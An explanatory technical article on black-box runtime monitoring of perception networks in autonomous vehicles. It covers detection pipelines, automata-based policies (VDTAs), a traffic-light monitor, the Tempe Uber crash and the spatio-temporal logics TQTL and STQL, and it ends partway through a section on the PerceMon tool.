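# Black-box runtime monitoring of neural-network perception in autonomous vehicles

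## What is a runtime monitor for a perception network?

A self-driving car recognises other road users with a perception network, a neural network (usually convolutional) that turns sensor data into labels, bounding boxes and confidence scores. The car's other software steers and brakes according to those outputs. A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the outputs while the car drives and raises an alarm when they break a requirement. People write the requirements in advance, in a formal language that a computer can evaluate. A black-box monitor checks the outputs without access to the network's internals.

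### From camera image to steering command

Autoware, an open-source driving platform, shows where such a monitor fits. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) describes Autoware's software as a pipeline of perception, planning, control and vehicle modules. Jung, Paek and Kong found in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (2025) that Apollo, the open platform of the Chinese company Baidu, has much the same modules.

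Suppose a camera photographs a street just as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The image goes to a detector such as YOLO, a convolutional network that outputs a list of rectangular boxes, one for each object it finds. A post-processing step then cleans the list. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, give the example of non-max suppression, which deletes a box that overlaps another with a higher probability. Next, a tracker compares the list with earlier ones and assigns each object an identity, so that the pedestrian counts as the same person from one image to the next. The tracker SORT does this partly with Kalman filters, which use earlier, noisy measurements to predict where a moving object should be.

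The planner combines the objects with the car's own position and computes a trajectory, a series of waypoints for the car to pass through. The controller turns the waypoints into a steering angle and an acceleration, and in Autoware's default settings it holds each pair of values for at most 0.03 seconds. After the car moves, its new position, heading and speed go back to the perception stage, and the next image arrives. If the detector has missed the pedestrian and no other sensor has detected them, the planner computes the trajectory as though the pedestrian were not there.

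Real vehicles run several networks at once. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, lists separate networks in Apollo for objects, traffic lights, lanes and the future paths of other road users. The object detector is the simplest to follow because its output has a standard format. A frame is one camera image and the outputs computed from it. An entry in a frame might contain the class "pedestrian", the confidence 0.91, the corner coordinates of a box and the track identity 17.

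The Robot Operating System (ROS), which carries messages between Autoware's modules, has a message format for this called *Detection2D*. It holds class probabilities, a two-dimensional box and an identity that should stay the same whenever the same object reappears. The identity field may be empty, since a detector working on one image cannot fill it. Autoware's own object list is more detailed. According to the Autoware Foundation, each entry has a probability that the object exists, separate from the confidence in its class, as well as a shape, a motion and predicted paths. Another ROS message format distinguishes detected objects from tracked ones. Only the position and shape of a detected object should be treated as valid. Tracked objects also have a usable velocity and acceleration, because a program has matched them across several frames.

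### What testing and proof leave open

Cheng and colleagues list four ways a detector can go wrong: it misses an object, reports one that isn't there, assigns the wrong class, or draws the box too large or too small. Engineers look for these errors before the car goes on the road, usually by running the network on images that people have labelled and counting the disagreements.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) raised the question of how to specify a module that tells humans from other objects. Nobody can write such a specification from first principles in terms of pixels. In practice, engineers treat the labelled data as the specification, as *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) observes. A good test score therefore describes performance only on a finite set of pictures. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider,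 Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) points out that testing cannot cover every edge case, and that retraining for each new kind of failure is impractical once a system is in use.

Mathematical proof looks like the way out, because a proof can cover more images than anyone could ever test. The usual property is local robustness. Take one image $x_0$ and a small number $\varepsilon$, and prove that for every image $x$

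$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x) = \text{class}(x_0),$$

that is, no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel can alter the label. All the images that the proof covers are near-copies of $x_0$. Outside that range there is no guarantee, as *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) stresses, and a pedestrian in a posture that no chosen image contains lies outside. If the network mislabels $x_0$ itself, the formula can also hold for a whole neighbourhood of mistakes.

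The proofs also take a lot of computation. Researchers have compared their proof tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition tested eight teams' tools on 25 varied sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Under the 2026 rules, a simple problem might consist of one input image for a classifier of handwritten digits, one value of $\varepsilon$ and a time limit. Each set may take at most six hours, so a set of a hundred such images would allow an average of 3.6 minutes per image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still calls the verification of neural networks an open problem. Detectors are harder to verify than digit classifiers because they output a whole list of boxes.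 Some researchers have proved bounds on how far a disturbance can shift the box of a detector that finds a single object, but *LipSSD* (2026) describes this line of work as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

*CAMUS* (2019) describes a deeper obstacle that faster tools would not remove. To state formally that the network has detected all the pedestrians in an image, one must already have a way to determine from the image whether it contains pedestrians and where they are. A faultless way to do that would solve the original problem and make the network unnecessary. Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids this difficulty by comparing the network's outputs on two images, without reference to what is actually in the scene.

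### Trace, policy and verdict

Runtime verification checks what the system actually does instead of trying to cover every possible image. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, describes a monitor as a program that takes in events or variable updates from a running system and compares them with a formal specification. The monitor can work online, during the drive, or offline, on recorded logs. For a perception network, the trace is the incoming sequence of frames and other signals, and the specification is a set of policies.

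At each frame the monitor returns a verdict. A drive has no fixed end, so the monitor only ever has the beginning of the trace, and a plain yes or no will not do. Bollig (2026), in his lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, uses three values. For a policy $\varphi$ and the frames $u_1 \dots u_n$ received so far, with no model of the system to rule any future out, they come to this:

$$V(u_1 \dots u_n)=\begin{cases}\text{satisfied} & \text{if every continuation satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{violated} & \text{if no continuation satisfies } \varphi,\\ \text{not yet decided} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

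For the policy that no track ever changes its class from pedestrian to car, the verdict begins as undecided. If track 17 is a pedestrian in one frame and a car in the next, the verdict becomes violated and stays so, since nothing later can undo the change. It can never become satisfied, because a later frame could always contain the forbidden change. A policy with a deadline, such as "The detector delivers its first list within ten frames of starting", is settled by the tenth frame. Many safety requirements resemble the first example, so for most of a drive the absence of an alarm means only that no violation has occurred yet.

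Proof and monitoring can work together where a good model exists. Luckcuck cites a project in which researchers modelled a vehicle and its surroundings and proved that the modelled vehicle always keeps a safe distance. A monitor then checked on the road that the surroundings still matched the model, and the vehicle made a safe stop if they did not. For Autoware's controller, Ishii similarly proved properties of an abstract model of steering and acceleration, then checked in simulation whether the real controller stayed within the model's assumptions. This method suits a controller because a car's motion follows known equations. No such equations describe what a pedestrian looks like, so a monitor for a perception network has to start from weaker requirements.

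A monitor also can't catch an error until after it has happened. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception module that runs at ten frames per second and stops detecting an object. At 50 km/h the car covers about 1.4 metres per frame, so if the monitor waits five frames before reporting a lost object, the car travels about seven metres before the alarm.

### No ground truth while driving

A monitor for a conventional system can often measure the quantity named in the policy. If a tank must stay below a certain pressure, for example, the monitor can read a pressure gauge. A perception monitor has no equivalent measurement of whether there is a pedestrian ahead. People labelled the test images after they were taken, but nobody does that for a car in traffic. Cheng and colleagues note that the ground truth is unavailable for comparison at run time, so no monitor can detect any of the four kinds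 of error directly.

The network's own confidence cannot replace the missing ground truth. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the output gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

A monitor has to rely on indirect evidence, which Cheng and colleagues sort into four kinds. It can compare the output with that of another sensor, apply domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, check whether the outputs are consistent over time, or examine how the network reached its decision. Only the last requires access to the network's internals. Suppose a pedestrian appears in eight successive frames, is absent from the ninth and returns in the tenth. The monitor cannot directly verify whether anyone is on the road, but people do not vanish for a tenth of a second, so a policy can treat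 the gap as a violation. This may be a false alarm, because a passing van could have hidden the pedestrian in the ninth frame, in which case the detector was right.

### Leaving the network closed

Schotschneider and colleagues classify monitors by whether they observe the network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. An input monitor examines the image, for instance to check whether it resembles the training data. An activation monitor compares the network's internal values with those from training. A black-box monitor in the strict sense uses only the network's outputs and other signals in the vehicle.

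Authors define "black-box" differently. *MarMot* (2023) calls SelfOracle and DeepGuard black-box because they work from the camera images, and calls a monitor white-box if it uses attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence the network's decision. Bollig calls a system a black box when no reliable model of it exists and an observer can only watch it run. By that definition, a perception network is a black box even to the engineers who have its weights. The strict sense of the term suits policies about labels and bounding boxes, which don't refer to pixels or activations.

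Driving software is modular, which makes such a monitor easy to attach. In ROS, a module publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, without tracking who receives them, and any other program can subscribe. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) connected its monitor to a driving simulator this way. The simulated camera published images, YOLO and a tracker published their results, and the monitor subscribed to the topics a controller would use. ROS detection messages omit the source image by default, so a program that needs it has to fetch it separately and match the timestamps.

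What the monitor can find depends on where it subscribes. If it subscribes directly to the detector's output, it receives each frame's errors before later software smooths them over, but it may have no identities to follow an object between frames. The tracker's output includes identities, but either program may have caused a violation. For example, a track can change its class because the network mislabelled a pedestrian or because the tracker joined two different objects. The monitor can also subscribe to the vehicle's speed and heading, which help separate an object's motion from the car's, and to a map, which gives the position of lanes and crossings. Radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) are further sources, and both have their own detection algorithms in Autoware and Apollo.

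Treating the network as a black box has practical advantages. The proof tools scale poorly to large networks, whereas the work a black-box monitor does depends on the policy and the number of objects in the list, not on the size of the network. Many networks also can't be inspected. Jung and colleagues note that closed platforms such as NVIDIA's DriveWorks restrict modification, and a carmaker that buys a detector may get only a program that takes images and returns boxes. A black-box monitor can also check components written in different programming languages. Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored a detector written in C and C++ and a tracker written in Python after converting the results of both into standard messages.

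An external monitor also leaves the monitored component unchanged, which Schotschneider and colleagues count as an advantage because it avoids retraining and keeps an existing certification intact. If the manufacturer does retrain the network, a black-box monitor is easier to maintain than an activation monitor, whose stored patterns are specific to one set of weights and which engineers must rebuild when the weights change. A policy that pedestrians do not turn into cars still applies to the new network. A policy with a numeric threshold, such as a confidence of 0.8, may need retuning if the new network is systematically more or less confident than the old one.

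## How can an automaton check a network's outputs?

A requirement such as "no track changes from pedestrian to car" can be written as an automaton, which has a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. The monitor is a program that applies these rules as each frame arrives. *Runtime Verified Neural Networks for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Tripuramallu, Anand and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking convolutional networks this way. Users write their safety policies as valued discrete timed automata (VDTAs), and the monitor treats the network as a black box.

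The VDTA notation comes from industrial control. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes an earlier use, in which engineers placed protective modules between a plant's controllers and the physical process. VDTAs add numeric signals, internal variables and conditions on transitions to the older discrete timed automaton. The numeric signals make VDTAs usable for perception, because a detector's confidences and box coordinates are numbers.

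### The parts of a VDTA

Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Interchange for Adaptive Re-use of Intelligent Cyber-Physical System Controllers*, define a VDTA as a list of seven items:

$$\mathcal{A} = (L,\; l_0,\; F,\; X,\; I,\; O,\; \Delta).$$

$L$ is a finite set of locations (the automaton's states), and $l_0$ is the one it starts in. $F$ contains the accepting locations, where the trace so far complies with the policy. $X$ is a finite set of clocks. $I$ contains the input channels, which carry values the system receives from its surroundings, and $O$ contains the output channels, which carry values it produces. For a perception network, the car's speed and map position could go in $I$ and the labels and confidences in $O$. $\Delta$ is the set of transitions between locations.

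Time passes in ticks. At each tick, every channel supplies a value and the automaton takes exactly one transition, which may lead back to the same location. A clock is a whole number that goes up by one per tick, so it counts frames rather than seconds. Each transition has a guard, a condition that must hold for the automaton to take that transition. The guard can test data ("the confidence is at least 0.8"), test a clock ("more than two ticks have passed"), or compare a clock with a value computed from the data. A transition can also reset chosen clocks to zero.

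Suppose the automaton is in location $l$ with clock values $\chi$ when the channel values $\eta$ arrive. The clocks advance first, then the guard $G$ applies, and any resets come last:

$$(l,\chi)\xrightarrow{\;\eta\;}(l',\chi')\quad\text{if } G(\chi+1,\eta)\text{ holds, where }\chi'=(\chi+1)[R\leftarrow 0]$$

and $R$ is the set of clocks that the transition resets.

Pearce and colleagues give a policy for a small racing car that measures distances with lidar. The policy allows normal driving until something comes within 1.2 units of the front of the car. After that, it allows normal driving again only when six readings in a row exceed 1.2, so that a single noisy reading cannot restore it. The automaton has two locations, "drive" and "warn". Each reading of 1.2 or less leads to "warn" and sets the clock $x$ to zero. A reading above 1.2 leads back to "drive" only if $x \ge 6$. The clock advances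 by 1 at each reading before the automaton checks this guard, so the guard is met on the sixth clear reading in a row. If the automaton checked the guard before advancing the clock, the car would need seven clear readings.

To be usable as a monitor, such an automaton must also be deterministic and complete. It is deterministic if no frame can satisfy the guards of two transitions from the same location, and complete if every frame satisfies at least one guard from each location. If an engineer wrote one rule for confidences above 0.8 and another for those below it, the automaton would be incomplete because it would have no transition for a confidence of exactly 0.8.

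"Warn" is not an accepting location, but the car can leave it. Pearce and colleagues call a non-accepting location a "trap" if no path leads from it back to an accepting one. A safety policy needs a trap to represent a violation, because the verdict "violated" is final.

### Reacting within the tick

VDTAs assume that in each tick the system reads its inputs, computes, and emits its outputs before the next tick begins. This assumption comes from synchronous programming languages, which engineers use for control software. Computation therefore counts as instantaneous, and the monitor gives its verdict on a frame in the same tick that it receives the frame.

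*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) explains that control software interacts continuously with its surroundings, so it cannot stop or delay its reaction while another program checks it. The paper's monitors also correct the system's inputs and outputs, but a monitor that only raises alarms must meet the same deadline for its alarm to be useful in the current frame.

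With a camera that delivers ten images per second, a tick lasts 0.1 seconds, and the network, the post-processing and the monitor must all finish within that time. The monitor takes little of it, since it evaluates a few guards and stores only the current location and the clock values, not the trace. The network is more likely to cause a delay. If it needs 0.13 seconds for an image, its list arrives after the next image has come in. A monitor that ticks whenever a list arrives then counts too few frames, and "two consecutive frames" no longer means 0.2 seconds.

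Pearce, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* that most work on guarantees for neural-network controllers covers what the controllers compute but not how long they take. An engineer can make a late list visible to the monitor by using a timer to trigger the monitor's ticks and giving "no list received" its own value on a channel. A second policy can then limit how often that value may occur.

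### A pedestrian who disappears

An example policy is that once the detector has reported a pedestrian with a confidence of at least 0.8, it may not omit that pedestrian for more than two consecutive frames before the car has passed the crossing.

The monitor needs two values per frame. The first, $c$, is the highest confidence among the pedestrians in the detector's list, or 0 if the list contains none. The second, $p$, comes from the map and the car's position and is true once the car has passed the crossing. It becomes false again when the next crossing comes into range. One clock, $x$, counts the frames since the last report. The automaton has four locations, all accepting except "violation":

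| Location | Condition | Next location | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | not $p$, and $c \ge 0.8$ | tracked | reset to 0 |
| idle | anything else | idle | runs on |
| tracked or lost | $p$ | idle | runs on |
| tracked or lost | not $p$, and $c > 0$ | tracked | reset to 0 |
| tracked | not $p$, and $c = 0$ | lost | runs on |
| lost | not $p$, $c = 0$ and $x \le 2$ | lost | runs on |
| lost | not $p$, $c = 0$ and $x > 2$ | violation | runs on |
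| violation | any frame | violation | runs on |

Writing the table requires deciding whether a box with a confidence of only 0.4 counts as a report after the first confident one, which the English sentence doesn't specify. In this automaton such a box counts, because the 0.8 threshold applies only in "idle". A stricter engineer could apply the threshold in the other rows too, but this would cause more false alarms when the pedestrian is partly hidden.

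Now suppose that the car is approaching the crossing, so that $p$ is false throughout, and that seven frames arrive:

| Frame | Confidence | Clock when the guard applies | Transition | Clock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | idle → tracked | 0 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1 | tracked → tracked | 0 |
| 3 | none | 1 | tracked → lost | 1 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 2 | lost → tracked | 0 |
| 5 | none | 1 | tracked → lost | 1 |
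| 6 | none | 2 | lost → lost | 2 |
| 7 | none | 3 | lost → violation | 3 |

The verdict is "not yet decided" for the first six frames and "violated" from the seventh onward. The gap in frame 3 causes no alarm because the detector reports a pedestrian again in frame 4.

At ten frames per second and 50 km/h, the car travels about 4.2 metres between the last report and the alarm. A policy with no tolerance would have raised an alarm at frame 3. Someone still has to choose the tolerance that the automaton makes explicit.

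The policy also has loopholes. If the detector never reports a pedestrian with confidence above 0.79, the automaton stays in "idle", however close the car gets. After one confident report, the detector could also report the pedestrian only in every third frame without ever causing a violation. The policy could close this second loophole by allowing at most ten missed frames per crossing in total. The automaton could count them with an internal variable that goes up only in frames without a report. A clock wouldn't work because it advances at every tick.

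### VDTAs in driving systems

Tripuramallu and colleagues applied their approach to an autonomous vehicle. They trained convolutional networks with Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much reward each action is likely to bring. They built the networks into some of the vehicle's key components and attached monitors to the system.

A network trained by Q-learning usually outputs a score for each action, such as braking or steering left, while a detector outputs a list of boxes. A VDTA can check both in much the same way because its guards can compare any numbers. A policy for the Q-learning network might forbid the action "accelerate" while an obstacle is closer than a set distance. For a detector, the guards would refer to classes and confidences.

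Tripuramallu and colleagues conclude that the monitors could make the overall system safer and more reliable. They presented the work at VORTEX, a workshop on runtime monitoring. In *Welcome from the Chairs*, Ancona and Audrito (2024) describe the workshop's six full papers as "original and partially developed contributions". Each paper had four reviews and a light revision. The study shows that VDTA monitors can run alongside convolutional networks in a driving system, but it doesn't establish what share of a detector's errors they would catch.

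Pearce and colleagues tested a racing car that drove at full throttle while a neural network steered it from lidar distances. They ran 1,000 trials in each setting. A single car never crashed on an empty track, but it crashed in 30.8% of trials with one pedestrian who might appear at any time, and in 53.0% with two. The researchers then added controllers for braking, swerving and keeping a distance, and wrote a VDTA for each group of controllers to define when the car could use that group. The crash rate for a single car fell to zero. In the hardest setting, with three cars and two pedestrians, the rate fell from 85.5% to 0.6%.

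The original car could not slow down, so much of the improvement must come from the brakes. The trials don't show how the same controllers would have performed under a simpler switching rule. The automata also read the distance to the nearest obstacle directly from the lidar, so an error in the neural network could not make them miss a pedestrian. A monitor that relies on a detector's list of objects could miss a pedestrian the detector left out.

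### The amber light

Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025), in *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, built a monitor for a car approaching a traffic light that changes from green to amber. Whether the car should stop or continue depends on two distances from the stop line. $X_C$ is the shortest distance in which the car can stop safely, and $X_0$ is the greatest distance from which it can clear the intersection before the light turns red. If $X_0$ is smaller than $X_C$, a car between the two is in the "dilemma zone", too close to stop safely and too far away to clear the intersection in time.

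For example, at 50 km/h, with an amber phase of three seconds, a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 2.5 m/s², $X_0$ is 41.7 metres and $X_C$ is 45.5 metres, ignoring the width of the intersection. The dilemma zone is therefore about four metres long. A car in the zone could still stop before the line by braking twice as hard, which would stop it in 26.2 metres.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji derived three rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention, which sets the meaning of traffic lights in most of continental Europe. If the light is red or amber and the car has reached $X_C$, the car must begin to brake gently. If the light changes from green to amber while the car is in the dilemma zone, the car must make an emergency stop. If the light changes from green to amber when the car is at $X_0$ or closer, the car must drive on. The convention lets a vehicle pass an amber light when it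 cannot stop safely, but does not prescribe an emergency stop.

They rephrased the rules using fixed sentence patterns and then translated them into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of steps. With $d$ for the distance to the stop line, the second rule becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{green}(t-1)\wedge \text{amber}(t)\wedge X_0<d<X_C \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{X}\,\text{EmergencyBraking}\big).$$

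$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". A VDTA could express the same rule without clocks. It would stay in a location "green" while the light is green. An amber frame with $d$ between the two distances would move it to a location "must brake", and the next frame would move it to a violation unless the car was in emergency-braking mode.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji wrote the monitor by hand in Python, and the code departs from the formulas in places. The first formula requires $d = X_C$, which a distance measured once per frame would almost never satisfy. The code instead tests whether the distance plus a small offset is at least $X_C$. The formula also refers to a red or amber light, whereas the code tests for red or for red and amber together, the phase that precedes green. Pearce and colleagues avoided such discrepancies by generating their monitoring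 code automatically from the VDTAs, although this does not prevent mistakes in the automata themselves.

The monitor gets the colour of the light from YOLO, the detector described earlier, and the distance from lidar points projected onto the camera image. It then requests a driving mode, such as emergency braking. The monitor checks the car's response to the light. Aniculaesei and Elhajji assume that the detector recognises the change from green to amber. If the detector misses the change, the condition to the left of the arrow is never true, and the rule counts as satisfied whatever the car does.

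Aniculaesei and Elhajji tested the system in AirSim, a driving simulator, using a manually controlled system in place of the autonomous one. In 100 runs on straight roads, the car approached a red light at target speeds of 30, 50 or 70 km/h and never broke the traffic-light rules. They couldn't test in rain or fog because of the simulator's limitations. They conclude that the monitor deals with the dilemma zone effectively, but they don't report in how many runs the light turned amber while the car was in that zone. The results therefore support the rule about red lights better than the rule about emergency stops.

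A second experiment placed the car at 27 distances between 1 and 85 metres from the light, with one run at each. The system found the relevant light in every run up to 76 metres and in none beyond that, and its distance measurements were accurate to within 0.4 metres. However, it wrongly identified lights meant for other lanes as relevant, one or two of them at 20 to 25 metres and three or four at less than 10 metres. The formulas refer to a single light with one colour and one distance, but a real intersection has several lights.

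### More than one pedestrian

VDTAs suit requirements about the order and timing of a fixed set of signals. For example, a detector must deliver its first list within ten frames, a driving mode must last until six clear readings have arrived, or an emergency stop must follow a certain change of colour. An engineer can write each requirement as a separate small automaton and run the automata in parallel.

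However, the length of a detector's list varies. One frame may contain two pedestrians and another forty, whereas a VDTA has a finite number of locations, clocks and channels, which the engineer must fix before the drive. One solution is to reduce the list to a single number. The racing car's policy uses the smallest distance in the central part of the lidar scan, and the pedestrian policy uses the highest confidence. This loses little for the lidar, because the nearest obstacle matters most. For the pedestrians, the highest confidence can hide the error the policy is meant to catch. Suppose a second person is waiting at the crossing and the detector reports them with 0.85 confidence in every frame. The highest confidence then never drops to zero, so the first pedestrian can vanish from frame 5 onwards without violating the policy.

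Another solution is to reserve slots for a fixed number of pedestrians, such as ten, each with its own clock and confidence channel. A single automaton for all ten would need a location for every combination of "idle", "tracked" and "lost", which makes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ locations, not counting the violation. Ten small automata running in parallel avoid this growth, but an eleventh pedestrian still has no slot.

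The monitor could also start a new copy of the automaton whenever the tracker assigns a new identity. This goes beyond the definition of a VDTA, since the number of copies changes during the drive, and it makes the verdict depend on the tracker. If pedestrian 17 disappears for one frame and returns as pedestrian 23, the copy for 17 keeps counting missed frames and reports a violation, even though the detector has found the person again. If the tracker gives the identity 17 to someone else standing nearby, the copy counts no missed frames.

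Separate copies of the automaton don't help with requirements that relate objects to one another, such as a rule that no two pedestrian boxes may overlap almost completely. Forty pedestrians form 780 pairs, and the pairs change whenever someone enters or leaves the image. To state such a rule once and apply it to every pair, the policy language needs variables that stand for objects, but a VDTA has variables only for values and clocks.

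## How are policies written about objects across frames?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and it was travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash. It never classified her as a pedestrian:

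| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
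| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

"Other" was the system's class for unknown objects. Whenever an object's class changed, the system ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. It therefore kept treating a woman walking across the road as a new object, which it usually assumed was standing still. The changing labels were only part of the cause, as the NTSB also found that the system could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed.

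*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha et al., 2022) cites the Tempe crash as a reason to state perception requirements formally. One of its policies requires a new object to receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. In Tempe, the change from "vehicle" to "other" would have violated this policy 5.2 seconds before impact. A more lenient policy that ignored "other" and forbade only changes between known classes would have raised an alarm at 2.6 seconds, when the system reclassified the "vehicle" as a "bicycle". The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking as hard as possible about two seconds before impact.

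Both policies assume that the monitor can tell that the "vehicle" and the "bicycle" are the same object. The NTSB reports that the system perceived the pedestrian as a new object after each change of class. If each new object also received a new identity, every identity would have had only one class, and the system would not have violated either policy. A policy based on position would avoid this problem by requiring two objects to have the same class if they are in nearly the same place in consecutive frames. A policy language can express this only if it can refer to any object in a frame, to an earlier frame, and to the area that two bounding boxes share.

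### The limits of signal temporal logic

Engineers often specify control systems in signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas describe how numeric signals change over time. For example, the formula

$$\Box\,(d<10 \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,2]}\, v<20)$$

means that whenever the distance $d$ to an obstacle is below 10 metres, the speed $v$ must be below 20 km/h at some point in the next two seconds. The symbol $\Box$ means "always", like the $\mathbf{G}$ in the traffic-light rule, and $\Diamond$ means "eventually". Each letter stands for one signal, which has one value at any moment.

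As with a VDTA, the number of objects an STL formula can describe is fixed in advance. Balakrishnan and colleagues explain that the engineer has to create a signal for every property of every object. Ten objects, each with a class, a confidence and four box coordinates, would need 60 signals.

STL also can't compare objects in different frames. Suppose an engineer wants to require that an object's confidence never fall more than a tenth below its value when the detector first reported it. The limit differs for each object and is known only during the drive. An STL formula can compare a signal with a constant such as 0.8, but it can't store a value from one frame and use it in another.

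### Choosing objects and freezing frames

Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, introduced timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) to remove these limits. It adds variables that stand for objects, and an operation called freezing, which stores the current time or frame number for later use. These are its main elements, in slightly simplified notation:

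| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Box\varphi$, $\Diamond\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds from now on; $\varphi$ holds now or at some later frame |
| $\bigcirc\varphi$, $\ominus\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the next frame; at the previous frame |
| $\varphi\,U\,\psi$, $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ | $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does; $\varphi$ has held since $\psi$ did |
| $\forall id@f.\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds for every object in the current frame, whose number is stored as $f$ |
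| $\exists id@f.\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds for at least one object in the current frame, whose number is stored as $f$ |
| $\text{now}-f$ | the number of frames since the monitor stored $f$ |
| $C(id)$, $P(id)$ | the object's class; its confidence |
| $id_1=id_2$ | both variables stand for the same track identity |

The monitor evaluates a quantifier by trying each object in the list in turn, so the same formula works whether the frame contains two pedestrians or forty.

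Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives an example in plain English. If the detector labels a cyclist with a probability above 70%, the probability must not fall below 60% in the next five frames. In TQTL this becomes:

$$\Box\,\forall id_1@f.\Big(C(id_1)=\text{cyclist}\wedge P(id_1)>0.7 \rightarrow \Box\big(\text{now}-f\le 5 \rightarrow \forall id_2.\,(id_2=id_1\rightarrow P(id_2)\ge 0.6)\big)\Big)$$

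At every frame, the monitor takes each object in turn and stores the frame number as $f$. If the object is a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, the part after the first arrow applies. For the next five frames, the monitor looks for an object $id_2$ with the same identity and checks that its confidence is at least 0.6. The policy needs $id_2$ because the object has a new entry in each frame's list.

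The English sentence doesn't cover the case where the cyclist disappears from the list after two frames. The formula is satisfied in that case, because no object has the identity $id_1$ and so the condition "for all $id_2$, if $id_2=id_1$" applies to nothing. To require that the cyclist stay in the list, the engineer would replace the last part with $\exists id_2.\,(id_2=id_1\wedge P(id_2)\ge 0.6)$, which means "there is an object with this identity, and its confidence is at least 0.6".

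Such policies compare a detector's outputs only with one another, so they don't need labelled images. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) uses TQTL to compare two convolutional detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and proposes TQTL as a measure of quality that can be informative even without ground truth.

### Adding boxes, areas and distances

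TQTL can refer to an object's class and confidence but not to its place in the image. Spatio-temporal quality logic (STQL) adds the bounding boxes and treats each one as a set of points, so that a formula can combine boxes and measure the result:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $BB(id)$ | the object's bounding box |
| $A\sqcap B$, $A\sqcup B$, $\overline{A}$ | the region shared by $A$ and $B$; the region covered by either; everything outside $A$ |
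| $\text{Area}(A)$ | the area of the region |
| $ED$ | the distance between chosen points of two boxes, such as their centres |
| $Lat$, $Lon$ | the horizontal and vertical positions of a box's edge or centre |

STQL can also test whether a region is empty, for example to check that two boxes do not touch. With these additions, an engineer can write the position-based policy for the Tempe crash:

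$$\forall id_1@f_1.\,\ominus\,\forall id_2@f_2.\Big(\text{Area}(B_1\sqcap B_2)\ge 0.5\,\text{Area}(B_1\sqcup B_2)\rightarrow C(id_1)=C(id_2)\Big)$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are short for $BB(id_1)$ and $BB(id_2)$. The monitor compares each object's box in the current frame with every box in the previous frame. If the intersection of two boxes is at least half the area of their union, the classes must match. The formula doesn't require the identities to match, so giving the pedestrian a new identity would not hide the change of class.

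Dividing by the combined area matters when one object passes in front of another. Suppose a pedestrian with a box of 40 by 100 pixels walks past a parked car with a box of 200 by 120. The pedestrian's box lies entirely inside the car's but makes up only 17% of the combined area, so the policy does not treat the two as one object. Two people passing close to each other have boxes of similar size, and the overlap could exceed the 50% threshold, but they normally have the same class. A pedestrian passing a cyclist could still cause a false alarm because their classes differ.

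### The buffer and the late verdict

PerceMon, a tool by Balakrishnan and colleagues, evaluates STQL formulas as frames arrive. Its core is a C++ library, and engineers add an interface for their own system. PerceMon can't keep a whole drive in memory, so it stores recent frames in a buffer and drops the oldest when a new one arrives.

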